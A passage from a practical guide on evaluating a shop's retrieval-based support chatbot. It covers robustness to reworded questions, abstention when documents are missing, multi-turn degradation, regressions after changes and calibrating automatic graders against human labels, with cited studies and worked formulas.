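Word-level noise hurt every model, but the typo test gave each word a 50% chance of a typo by default, and few customers type that badly. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at a higher setting. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step only slightly reduced its average loss from three kinds of word-level change, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Combining two changes usually increased the loss, and some pairs lowered Qwen 3 8B's performance on one benchmark by about 45%. A chatbot may therefore do much worse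 with a customer who types badly, leaves out words and pastes in an error message than it does in a test of typos alone.

The paraphrases lowered accuracy only a little for every model except GPT-5, and sometimes raised it for open models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may cope well with rewording, or that a model that paraphrases a question may standardise the language and make it easier. The shop's validator can avoid this uncertainty by taking rewordings from customers' emails. Romanou and colleagues didn't test slang or other languages, so the validator also has to find or write those versions.

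A model can change many of its answers when questions are reworded, even if its average accuracy falls only slightly. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions and tested 34 older models on them. On average, a model gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions. Most models lost accuracy, but the loss was smaller because some changes turned wrong answers into right ones. Greater consistency went with higher accuracy only in the larger models. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate.

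The two studies seem to disagree about whether noise changes the ranking of models. In *Brittlebench*, a single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. Lunardi and colleagues found that rankings barely changed, with rank correlations above 0.9 on every benchmark. But their models ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, so small losses rarely changed the order. They also tested only paraphrases, while in *Brittlebench* padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the order most. A shop choosing between two models with similar scores should therefore compare them on several kinds of wording.

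### Right every time

Newer models do much better, but scoring them on a single try still misses some unreliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related questions, and each model answered every prompt six times.

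The main score estimates how often a model would get all four prompts right four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. For one prompt with c right answers out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is:

c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3) ÷ (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

A prompt scores 1 if all six answers are right, but only 1/3 if five are. The family's score is the product of its four prompt scores, so a single wrong answer out of 24 lowers it from 1 to 1/3.

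The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter score. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest stricter score, 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter score, partly because it refused 1.6% of the time and refusals count as failures. If mistakes were independent, a model that got 97% of answers right would get 16 in a row right about 61% of the time. The 86% average is much higher, so the best models' failures are concentrated in relatively few prompts.

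The scores don't translate directly into failure rates for a shop. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed, and 58% of the prompts include an image. Misreading images caused about three-quarters of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the nine best models scored 83% to 97%. The related questions aren't always rewordings, because a changed name or layout may change the right answer. Working with only pen and paper, people answered 91% of the original questions correctly on a single try.

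Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% on the strict measure at its highest reasoning setting and 35.3% at a low one. If the builders of the shop's chatbot plan to use a low setting because it is faster and cheaper, the validator has to test at that setting.

As with offensive replies, the single-try failure rate is the better guide to how many customers will be affected. The builders can use the stricter score to see whether the errors come from a few questions the chatbot answers unreliably or are spread across many.

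### Separating wording from chance

When a chatbot answers a reworded question differently, the new wording may be the cause, or the answer might have changed even with the same wording. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

Romanou and colleagues divide the variation in right and wrong answers into a part due to the question and a part due to the wording. If pᵢ is the share of wordings in which the chatbot answers question i correctly, and p̄ is the average of these shares, then:

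question part = average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

wording part = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

brittleness = wording part ÷ (question part + wording part)

In the example of 100 questions in five wordings, brittleness is 0% if the same ten questions fail in every wording. If 50 questions each fail in only one wording, the question part is 0.01 and the wording part is 0.08, so brittleness is 89%. Average accuracy is 90% in both cases.

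By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half of the variation in most of the open models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. However, Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the share attributed to wording includes ordinary variation between runs, and they treat it as an upper limit. This run-to-run variation matters a great deal for a chatbot that picks its words partly at random. If every answer had the same independent 10% chance of being wrong, five wordings would give a brittleness of about 80% even if wording had no effect.

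Repeated runs separate the two causes. Suppose the shop's validator asks two questions in three wordings, ten times each (the numbers are invented):

| Question | Right answers in wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund period | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 20 of 30 |
| Laptop charger | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 20 of 30 |

Both questions have an accuracy of 67%, but for different reasons. The refund question fails only in its third wording, perhaps because that wording uses slang that retrieval can't match to the refund page. The charger question fails about a third of the time in every wording, so rewriting the search won't help unless retrieval varies between runs.

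To do this for a whole test set, the validator calculates pᵢⱼ, the share of runs in which the chatbot answers question i correctly in wording j. The run part is the average of pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ), and the wording part is the variance of pᵢⱼ across wordings of the same question, averaged over questions. The run and wording parts are 0 and 0.222 for the refund question, and 0.220 and 0.002 for the charger question. With two or three runs, chance differences between wordings make the wording part too large, so ten runs of fewer questions may be more informative.

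A check that takes less work is to ask each original question twice and its misspelled version once. Suppose that among 200 questions, repeating the original changes the verdict on eight, four in each direction. The misspelled version changes the verdict on 20 questions, 16 from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The net loss is 12 correct answers, or six percentage points. If typos made no difference and the questions were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time, so the typos probably caused the drop.

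### Checking that a rewording kept its meaning

A chatbot can fail a test unfairly if the rewording changes the meaning of the question. "Can I return headphones I haven't used?" and "Can I return headphones I've used?" differ by little more than one word but have opposite answers. A typo can also change the meaning, by turning "unused" into "used" or a 65-watt charger into a 45-watt one.

Romanou and colleagues count a change as preserving the meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. Three experts checked samples of the four riskiest changes: typos, missing small words, split words and merged words. GPT-5 then judged 2,400 pairs of original and changed questions, and its judgments agreed with the experts' 94% of the time. It found only five pairs in which the change had removed or altered something essential, for example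 by breaking up the phrase "greater than".

Three people rated, on a five-point scale, how well the paraphrases kept the original meaning. About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5, which could mean that the paraphrases were good or that the raters were lenient. To tell which, the researchers had mixed in some deliberately poor paraphrases. The shop's validator can do the same by including a few rewordings that drop a condition or change a date.

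Questions newly written by people or models need closer checking than mechanical changes. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 families after an audit found ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, problems with the automatic grader or variants that strayed from the original task. Lunardi and colleagues relied on indirect evidence, such as the steady rise in the number of different answers as they added paraphrases. But paraphrases that changed the meaning would also produce different answers, so faulty paraphrases may explain some of the inconsistency the researchers found.

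For the shop, a reviewer can read the original question, the new version and the expected answer, and decide whether that answer still fits. A judge model can screen the rest once its verdicts agree well with the reviewer's. Embedding similarity is less useful here, for the same reason as with answers. The software that adds typos should not change numbers, product codes or negations. Customers do mistype product codes, so the validator should test those separately, and the right response may be to ask which product the customer means.

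### False statements, refusals and offensive replies

The same measures work for other failures once the validator replaces "right" with "free of false statements" or "within the content rule". But a performance drop can make a serious deterioration look trivial when failures are rare. Suppose the shop's validator asks 1,000 legitimate questions about returns, refunds and warranties in four versions (the results are invented):

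| Version | Answers with a false statement | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 (0.7%) | 30 (3.0%) |
| Typos | 9 (0.9%) | 34 (3.4%) |
| Slang | 16 (1.6%) | 41 (4.1%) |
| Spanish | 5 (0.5%) | 118 (11.8%) |

With slang, the share of answers containing a false statement rises from 0.7% to 1.6%, which is more than double and above the shop's 1% limit. The performance drop is only 0.9%, because it is calculated from the share of answers without a false statement, which falls from 99.3% to 98.4%. The average standard deviation in XParaCon also understates such changes, because it is close to zero whenever failures are rare. For rare failures, the validator should report both failure rates, the difference in percentage points and the ratio between them.

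The average over the four versions is 0.9%, which would pass, but the shop's limit applies to reworded questions too, so the validator should check each version separately. The slang result is uncertain because 16 failures in 1,000 are consistent with a true rate of about 1.0% to 2.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.7% to 1.4%, the validator would need about 3,300 independent questions per version, or fewer if both versions use the same questions.

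In Spanish, the chatbot has its lowest rate of false statements, but it refuses more than twice as often as the shop will accept. A validator who looked only at false statements would conclude that the chatbot works best in Spanish.

For the hard gates, the useful figure is the share of questions for which at least one version produces a violation. To test for belittling replies, the validator can change the customer's name, nationality or dialect and check that the chatbot stays equally polite. If the validator makes a complaint angrier, the chatbot may reasonably add an apology, but it shouldn't insult the customer. The matched harmless and harmful requests in an over-refusal test are already expected-change tests, since the chatbot should answer the harmless request and decline the harmful one.

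Noise can also confuse the grader. If a judge model reads the customer's question along with the answer, the validator should always give it the original wording, so that typos affect only the chatbot. The grader may miss more false statements in Spanish than in English, which would make the 0.5% in the table too low, so a Spanish speaker should read a sample of the Spanish answers. The builders can check whether the refusals come from the input filter or from a search that fails to match Spanish questions to English pages.

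## Measuring robustness to changed context

Two customers of the invented shop can type exactly the same question and get different answers, because the chatbot reads more than the question. One may ask before the shop updates its pages and the other after, or one may ask straight away and the other after ten turns about something else. To measure these effects, the validator keeps the question fixed and changes the context:

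| Change | Right behaviour | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| The needed passage is missing | Abstain and offer a member of staff | Share of questions answered anyway |
| Irrelevant passages are present | Same answer | Fall in accuracy |
| Passages conflict, or one is out of date | Follow the current one, or report the conflict | Share of answers that repeat the old fact |
| The needed passage moves, or the context grows | Same answer | Gap between the best and worst position |
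| The customer spreads a request over several turns | Same final answer | Fall in score, and variation between runs |
| The builders change the system prompt or the model | No new failures | Share of right answers that become wrong |

For the first four changes, the validator should bypass the search and give the passages directly to the model. Otherwise, a change in the search results could be mistaken for a change in how the model uses the passages.

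### When the needed passage is missing

Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, describe the method behind KnowOrNot, the GovTech tool that removes facts from a knowledge base:

1. A language model breaks the documents into single facts.
2. It writes one question and one answer from each fact.
3. Filters discard questions that resemble each other, so that no remaining pair gives away the answer to another.
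4. For each question, the tool removes that question's own pair and gives the chatbot some or all of the others.
5. A judge model records whether the chatbot abstained. If it answered, a second check compares the answer with the removed one.

Foo and colleagues tested GPT-4o, in its November 2024 version, on 331 questions about immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving rules in Singapore. A basic prompt asked the model to cite a fact or write "no citation". A strict prompt told it to rely only on the context and otherwise to reply "I don't know". The table gives the share of questions on which it abstained, which should have been 100%:

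| Context | Basic prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | Not tested |
| All the remaining pairs | 26.6% | 49.2% |
| The five most similar pairs | 40.2% | 60.7% |

Even with the best combination, GPT-4o answered 130 of the 331 questions, and 87 of those answers were mostly wrong. The abstention figures are fairly reliable, because the judge model's judgments differed from people's on only four of 338 answers. But when Foo and colleagues had a Google model check the answers by searching the web, it accepted 59% of the mostly wrong ones.

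The test counts an answer from memory as a failure even if it is true. This makes sense for the shop's refund terms, which can change after the model is trained, but it may be too strict for general facts about batteries.

Newer models can do much better with a clear instruction. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked three-part questions when the reference text covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts. After Mohammadi added one sentence telling it to answer only from the material and to say when something was missing, the figure fell to zero. The same sentence cut the rate for the much older Llama 3.1 8B from 90% to 6%, but that model then withheld 7% of the answers it could have given. The zero is encouraging, but the study has only 30 cases, all by one author, so the true failure rate could easily be several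 per cent.

The remaining errors were mostly overstatements. For example, when the material gave the English score that "most programmes" require, a model would present it as the score the student needed. When Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as judge, it found such additions in 2% of its own answers to covered parts, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17%. The shop's chatbot could similarly change "most of our laptops use a 65-watt charger" to "your laptop uses a 65-watt charger", so the validator should include passages with words such as "most" and "usually".

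An instruction to abstain works less well on small open models. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 such models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40% and 99% of those questions, and some refused more than a quarter of the questions whose answers were in the documents. The validator should therefore run every question twice, with and without the needed passage, and report both error rates.

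Chen and colleagues also show how such a test can become too easy. If the validator pairs a refund question with a page about televisions, the difference in vocabulary is enough to reveal the mismatch. In one public dataset, counting shared words separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly (an AUROC-style score of 0.99, where chance is 0.5), but scored only 0.57 when people had written unanswerable questions about the same passage. Deleting a passage also shortens the context, which is another clue that the question can't be answered. A harder test replaces the refund page with a related one, such as the gift-card page, and keeps the number of passages the same.

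### When irrelevant passages are present

Search software usually returns a fixed number of passages, so a useful passage often comes with several that don't help. Recent results suggest that how well a model ignores the unhelpful ones depends on the model and on the passages, although IMDA expects models to ignore them well.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that adding documents without the answer cut a base model's scores on factual questions by 30–40%, compared with giving it no documents. The model had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Training on examples with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%. The model had to answer from memory with or without the documents, so the test shows that irrelevant text can interfere with recall. The drop may be smaller for a chatbot that is also given a document containing the answer.

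Passages on the right topic are a harder test than random ones. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) describes an experiment that mixed related passages without the answer into long contexts of easier filler, and measured how much of the damage came from the first few:

drop ratio = accuracy lost when 10% of the filler is on topic ÷ accuracy lost when all of it is

Suppose the shop's chatbot answers 90% of charger questions correctly when the filler is all unrelated, 82% when a tenth of the filler describes other chargers, and 78% when all of it does. The first tenth accounts for 8 of the 12 percentage points lost, a drop ratio of 67%. In the experiment, similar early losses appeared across models and datasets. If the shop's chatbot behaves the same way, halving the number of misleading passages will help little, and the builders need a search that excludes nearly all of them.

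To find which passage is doing the harm, the validator can remove one statement at a time. Shomee and colleagues measure how the removal changes the model's confidence in its original answer:

contribution of a statement = confidence with the full context − confidence without that statement

Confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the words of the answer. If confidence is 0.80 with the full context and 0.50 without the line about the 30-day limit, that line contributes 0.30. If removing a line about televisions raises confidence to 0.84, that line contributes −0.04 and is a distraction. GPT-4o and Gemini did not supply these probabilities, so Shomee and colleagues calculated them with smaller open models. The smaller models may rely on different statements than the tested model did.

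### When passages conflict or are out of date

Suppose the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, and the old page stays in the document collection. The validator can test four contexts:

| Pages given to the model | Right answer |
|---|---|
| New page only | 14 days |
| Both pages, with dates | 14 days |
| Both pages, without dates | The pages disagree, so a member of staff will confirm |
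| Old page only | No right answer is possible unless the page shows that it has expired |

The last case tests the shop's upkeep of its documents more than its chatbot. For the two middle cases, a useful measure is:

outdated-answer rate = answers that state the old fact ÷ questions asked with both pages present

The validator should ask each question twice, once with the old page first and once with it last. If 12 of 100 answers give the old period when the old page comes first and 4 of 100 do when it comes last, the average rate is 8%, and the model's answers depend partly on the order of the pages instead of their dates.

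In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), altering just one retrieved document to create a conflict lowered a model's accuracy on medical exam questions from 35% to 23%. The model's accuracy was poor to begin with, so a better model might be less affected.

A wrong passage can also lead a model to answer despite an instruction to abstain. Setiawan, in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), tested models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Models that reliably abstained without evidence answered in up to 74% of cases when given a fluent but wrong passage, and 63% of those answers repeated the name planted in it. A chatbot that passes the missing-passage test may therefore still repeat last year's promotion. The results cover only small models and planted errors, but the shop can run the same test with its own expired pages, which are more realistic.

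### When the passage moves or the context grows

Some models use a passage less well when it sits in the middle of a long context. To measure this, the validator puts the needed passage first, in the middle and last, keeps everything else the same, and calculates:

position gap = accuracy at the best position − accuracy at the worst position

Context length needs a separate test that adds filler while keeping the passage in the same relative position. The filler should be equally relevant at every length. If longer contexts also contain more pages about similar chargers, the validator can't tell whether the length or the similar pages caused the errors.

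*NanoKnow* (2026) found both effects in a very small model, which did worst when the answer lay between irrelevant passages. In one arrangement, its accuracy fell from 45% with one irrelevant passage to 38% with four. Larger models may be less affected, but long contexts can lower their performance too. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of long conversations about building websites, limiting Claude 4 Sonnet's context to 10,000 tokens instead of 30,000 raised one score from 42.0 to 47.8. The same model scored 76.1 when it received everything in a single turn, so most of the loss came from something other than length.

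### When a request takes several turns

Customers often explain what they need over several messages. One might ask a shop's chatbot, "Can I send something back?" and then add that it is a pair of headphones, that she hasn't used them, and that they arrived five weeks ago. "Yes, within 30 days" is a fair reply to her first message, but once she says when they arrived, the correct answer is no.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models handle requests whose details arrive over several messages. They took 600 complete requests for code, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, table captions and summaries, and split each into small pieces of information. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user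 first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives the numbers in later messages.

Each model received every request in three forms: the original message, a single message listing all the pieces of the request, and a conversation in which another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. Laban and colleagues repeated each test ten times with 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

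Performance in conversation was 39% lower on average than with the original message. (A figure caption in the paper gives 35%, but the detailed results support 39%.) With the single list, performance was 95% of the original, so the loss came mainly from spreading the information over turns. Two turns were enough to cause the loss, and the two reasoning models did no better than the rest. Models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and stick to their first attempt.

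Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. For each request, they look at the scores from the ten runs:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is the score of a model's best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. For example, if the best runs score 90 and the worst 80 with a single message, but 85 and 35 in conversation, aptitude falls from 90 to 85 and unreliability rises from 10 to 50. Across the 15 models, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Turning off random word choice didn't eliminate the unreliability, and GPT-4o's best and worst runs were still about 30 points apart.

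Splitting the decline into aptitude and reliability makes the lost ability look smaller than many users would find it. Four of the six tasks score each answer as right or wrong. On those tasks, a model has an aptitude of 100 whether it succeeds in all ten runs or only three, so a decline from ten to three counts entirely as lost reliability. The shop should also report the plain average, since a customer has the conversation only once.

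### Newer models and chatbots with retrieval

Newer models still lose accuracy over several turns. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the same six kinds of task. On a scale of 0 to 100, the loss ranged from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B, with the older GPT-4o at 19.3. Grok 4.5 had the best single-message score but not the smallest loss, so a shop can't rely on single-message scores to choose a model for conversations.

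They also replayed the conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged". On the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, 51% of the failed conversations then succeeded, but 15% of the successful ones failed. Some of those results would have changed in any rerun, though the replacement also helped in a smaller comparison with unedited reruns. A model's own earlier replies can therefore mislead it, but removing them all is risky.

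The shop's chatbot also has to search its documents at every turn. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) split 750 factual questions into clues and tested ten models with seven search methods. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest. Unreliability rose by 47%. The losses are smaller than in the original study, but finding a short answer is closer to what a support chatbot does than writing code is.

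Handa and Azad trace the loss to two causes. First, rewording a question as a list of clues can make the search less effective before the conversation starts. A keyword search found 46% of the needed passages from the original question but only 19% from the list. Second, the conversation itself can lower scores. When the search found every needed passage in both forms, answers in conversation still scored 11.6 points lower. The shop's validator should therefore save the search query and the retrieved passages at every turn, to see which cause is responsible.

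Repeating the customer's earlier messages helps somewhat. When Laban and colleagues added a final message restating everything, GPT-4o's score rose from 59 to 77, still below the 93 it scored when given everything in a single message. In a live chat, there is no way to tell which message will be the last, and repeating everything at each turn raised the score only to 65. Training may help more. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to behave in conversation as they did with a single message, and closed 75–100% of the gap on arithmetic problems.

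### When a customer keeps suggesting answers

A chatbot that rightly abstains at first may give in later. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models medical questions and proposed the possible answers one turn at a time. In one version, every proposal was wrong and the model had to keep choosing "none of the above". On difficult clinical cases, GPT-5.2 lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy when it had a correct answer to defend, but 29.5 points when it had to keep abstaining. Many models abandoned an abstention about as often for a wrong suggestion as for a right one, so switching didn't show that they had recognised the right answer.

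The shop can copy this test by asking about a warranty that its documents don't cover, then suggesting "So it's two years?" and "Or three?" The measure is the share of conversations in which the chatbot never accepts a made-up period. A second set of conversations should end with a correct suggestion and the page that supports it, because a chatbot that never changes its answer is also unhelpful.

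Scores from real conversations are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' own questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. The later questions may have been harder in themselves, but nobody tested this by asking them separately in complete form. The validator can check this for the shop by rewriting each follow-up as a question that makes sense alone and asking it in a new conversation.

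### When the prompt or the model changes

A change to the system prompt can matter as much as a new model, as Mohammadi's added sentence shows. After either change, the validator should ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers one by one:

regression rate = answers that changed from right to wrong ÷ answers that were right before

If the old and new versions each give 20 wrong answers to the same 1,000 questions, both have a failure rate of 2%. But if 15 of the new version's errors are on questions the old version got right, the regression rate is 15/980, or about 1.5%. One of those 15 errors might be dangerous advice about a battery.

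Some answers change without any update, so the validator also needs to run the old version twice. If six of its right answers become wrong in the second run, the update probably accounts for only about nine of the 15 that became wrong after it. The runs should take place on the same day. Mohammadi found that, with random word choice turned off, a model gave the same verdicts on one case in nine of ten runs, but the opposite answer in all three runs six days later.

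If the builders change the prompt and the model together, the validator can test all four combinations of old and new prompt with old and new model. An instruction that made the old model suitably cautious may make the new one refuse too often.

### When the mix of customers changes

A chatbot's failure rate can rise after launch even if it answers every kind of question exactly as well as before. Suppose the shop measures refusals of legitimate requests in four segments, and then starts advertising in Spanish just before the January returns season (the figures are invented):

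| Segment | Refusal rate | Share in the test | Share in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, in English | 2% | 45% | 20% |
| Returns, refunds and warranties, in English | 3% | 30% | 45% |
| Deliveries, in English | 4% | 20% | 10% |
| Any subject, in Spanish | 12% | 5% | 25% |

Weighting the refusal rates by these shares, as with an oversampled topic, gives the overall rate:

- In the test: 0.9% + 0.9% + 0.8% + 0.6% = 3.2%
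- In January: 0.4% + 1.35% + 0.4% + 3.0% = 5.15%

With 18,000 legitimate requests a month, refusals rise from 576 to 927, which is more than the 900 that staff can handle. The chatbot stayed within the 5% limit in the test but now exceeds it, although the refusal rate within each segment is unchanged. The larger share of Spanish questions adds 2.4 percentage points, while the changes in the other three segments' shares together subtract 0.45, for a net rise of 1.95. The builders should therefore start with the Spanish refusals.

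The shop can make this calculation before launch. It can use last January's emails to see how the subjects change after Christmas, and the marketing team can estimate how many Spanish speakers the advertisements will bring. The validator can then calculate the failure rate for several likely mixes and check whether any rate exceeds a limit.

After launch, the validator sorts a random sample of live questions into the same segments and compares the shares. One simple measure of the difference is:

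mix shift = ½ × sum of the absolute differences in share

Here it is ½ × (25 + 15 + 10 + 20) = 35 percentage points, so 35% of the test questions would have to move to another segment to match January's mix. The topics that Sudjianto and colleagues use to draw test questions can serve as segments, but they don't cover language, season or type of customer, so the validator has to add those labels.

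The mix of questions within a segment can also change. If January's return questions are mostly about unwanted gifts, which the test barely covered, the 3% may no longer hold. To look for such changes, the validator can compare the embedding of each live question with those of the test questions and read the live questions that have no close match. Some will be messier versions of familiar questions, but others will be about something new, such as a smart lock that the shop began selling after the test. Reweighting can't predict the failure rate on an untested subject, so the validator has to write new test questions about it.

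The prediction also depends on how precisely the error rates of the growing segments are measured. If the 12% comes from 100 Spanish questions, its standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88/100) = 3.2 percentage points. At a 5% share, this adds only about 0.2 points to the standard error of the overall rate. At a 25% share, it adds about 0.8, so the true rate could easily be 4% or 6% instead of the predicted 5.15%. A shop that expects more Spanish-speaking customers should make Spanish questions a larger share of its test than they are of its current traffic.

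## Checking the automatic grader against people

Every measured failure rate depends on the grader. Suppose that 4% of the invented shop's answers contain a false statement. A grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% will flag about 8% of the answers, while one with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% will flag about 4.6%. If the shop switched from the first grader to the second between two versions of its chatbot, the measured failure rate would fall by almost half even if the answers were no better.

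### How well hallucination metrics agree with people

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared six types of hallucination metric on four datasets. They used 37 language models, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and five methods of choosing each next word. Two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval, came with labelled answers, which made it possible to measure each metric's agreement with the labels on five subsets:

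| Metric | Lowest agreement | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Combination of five metrics | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Q², which turns the answer into questions and checks them against the source | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Critic, an entailment classifier trained on dialogue | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Embedding similarity to the source | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| UniEval's consistency evaluator | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

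The judge model and Critic are scored by F1 and the others by a different measure, so small gaps in the table mean little. Random guessing would get about 0.5 on either measure.

The judge model was the only metric that agreed fairly well with the labels on every subset. Critic did well on Begin's conversations but was no better than guessing on HaluEval's. Kulkarni and colleagues call their judge GPT-4, but an appendix lists it as GPT-4o mini, so a current judge may well do better. Hussain and Kantarcioglu showed that comparing words alone almost separates HaluEval's good answers from its hallucinated ones, which makes the high scores on HaluEval less convincing.

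Some of the agreement with human labels was misleading. On one Begin subset, the consistency evaluator labelled 2,949 of 2,950 answers as hallucinated and still had an F1 of 0.75, because about 83% of the answers were hallucinated. The metrics correlated only weakly with one another and could rank chatbots differently. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their similarity scores but improved their results with Critic and the judge model.

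### Why scores from different benchmarks are not comparable

A detector that scores 0.85 on one benchmark may be worse than one that scores 0.75 on another. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, trace this to three choices that benchmark designers must make.

Benchmark makers first choose where the errors come from. They can collect mistakes that models make in normal use, set up conditions that provoke mistakes (such as withholding a needed document), or write false statements themselves. They also choose whether to use a single "hallucinated" label or to separate types of error, such as contradictions and unsupported additions. Finally, they choose whether to label whole answers, individual claims or stretches of text.

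In an example from Belikova and Rykov, the same detector output scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, entity or sentence.

People also disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov took 154 answers that several annotators had marked and scored each annotator against the majority of the others. The average score was 0.65 when measured by overlapping characters but only 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly. A detector that scored 0.29 on the stricter measure might be about as good as a person. Belikova and Rykov propose a looser measure that counts any marked text inside the annotated error as correct, but they show that marking a single character in each error gets a perfect score while covering only 3% of the erroneous text.

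### How a judge model's design changes its verdicts

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent models as judges, with three prompt lengths and four rating scales. For toxicity, 15 people had rated each of 521 sentences from 1 to 7. The judges' average ratings differed from people's by 0.16 points on average, while two toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective API, rated the sentences 1.03 and 0.82 points lower than people did. The comparison is a little unfair to the classifiers, because they estimate how likely a text is to be toxic, not how toxic it is.

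The choice of scale mattered most for toxicity. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges rated the sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale. Changing only the scale could move a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. Longer prompts that described each point on the scale reduced the problem. No model was consistently best. GLM-5.3, for example, ranked first in four of the 12 toxicity set-ups but ninth in two others. Averaging three judges that used different models cut the deviation from people's toxicity ratings by 35%.

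In a second task, the judges read 600 difficult exam questions with the reference answers and decided whether another model's answers were right. Their accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%, but judges with similar accuracy could make different kinds of mistake. Passing a wrong answer accounted for 81% of the judges' errors with a short prompt and 52% with a long one. A lenient judge would make the shop's chatbot look safer than it is, so the validator needs to know which way the judge errs as well as how often. Lowering the judges' reasoning effort had no clear effect on accuracy or leniency, which suggests that the shop can save money by doing so.

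These accuracy figures are probably too high. Where at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth, so a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would count as correct. People settled the 47 questions with less agreement. On those questions, two judges that differed only in their model gave opposite verdicts 36.5% of the time.

### Labelling a sample by hand

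Shared mistakes come to light only when people check the answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of research on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge model had checked it against people. For the shop, the check has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample from all the answers. Labelling only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but no missed failures.
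2. Have two people label each answer separately, using the written rule and without seeing the grader's verdict.
3. Measure how well the two people agree.
4. Have a third person settle the disagreements, and clarify the rule if the same kind keeps coming up.
5. Calculate the grader's sensitivity from the bad answers and its specificity from the good ones.

Simple agreement is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two labellers read 200 of the shop's answers. Both call six of them bad and 188 good, the first alone calls two bad, and the second alone calls four bad. They agree on 194 answers, or 97%, but on only six of the 12 that either of them called bad. Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

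kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The first labeller calls 4% of the answers bad and the second 5%, so chance agreement is 0.04 × 0.05 + 0.96 × 0.95 = 91.4%. Kappa is (0.97 − 0.914)/0.086 = 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha follows the same principle and can handle many labellers. In the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, alpha was 0.86 for how positive or negative a sentence was, but only 0.68 for toxicity. If the shop's labellers can't agree on what counts as belittling a customer, the shop needs to improve the rule before concluding that the grader is at fault.

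### Correcting the observed rate

Flagged answers are a mixture of real failures that the grader caught and good answers that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

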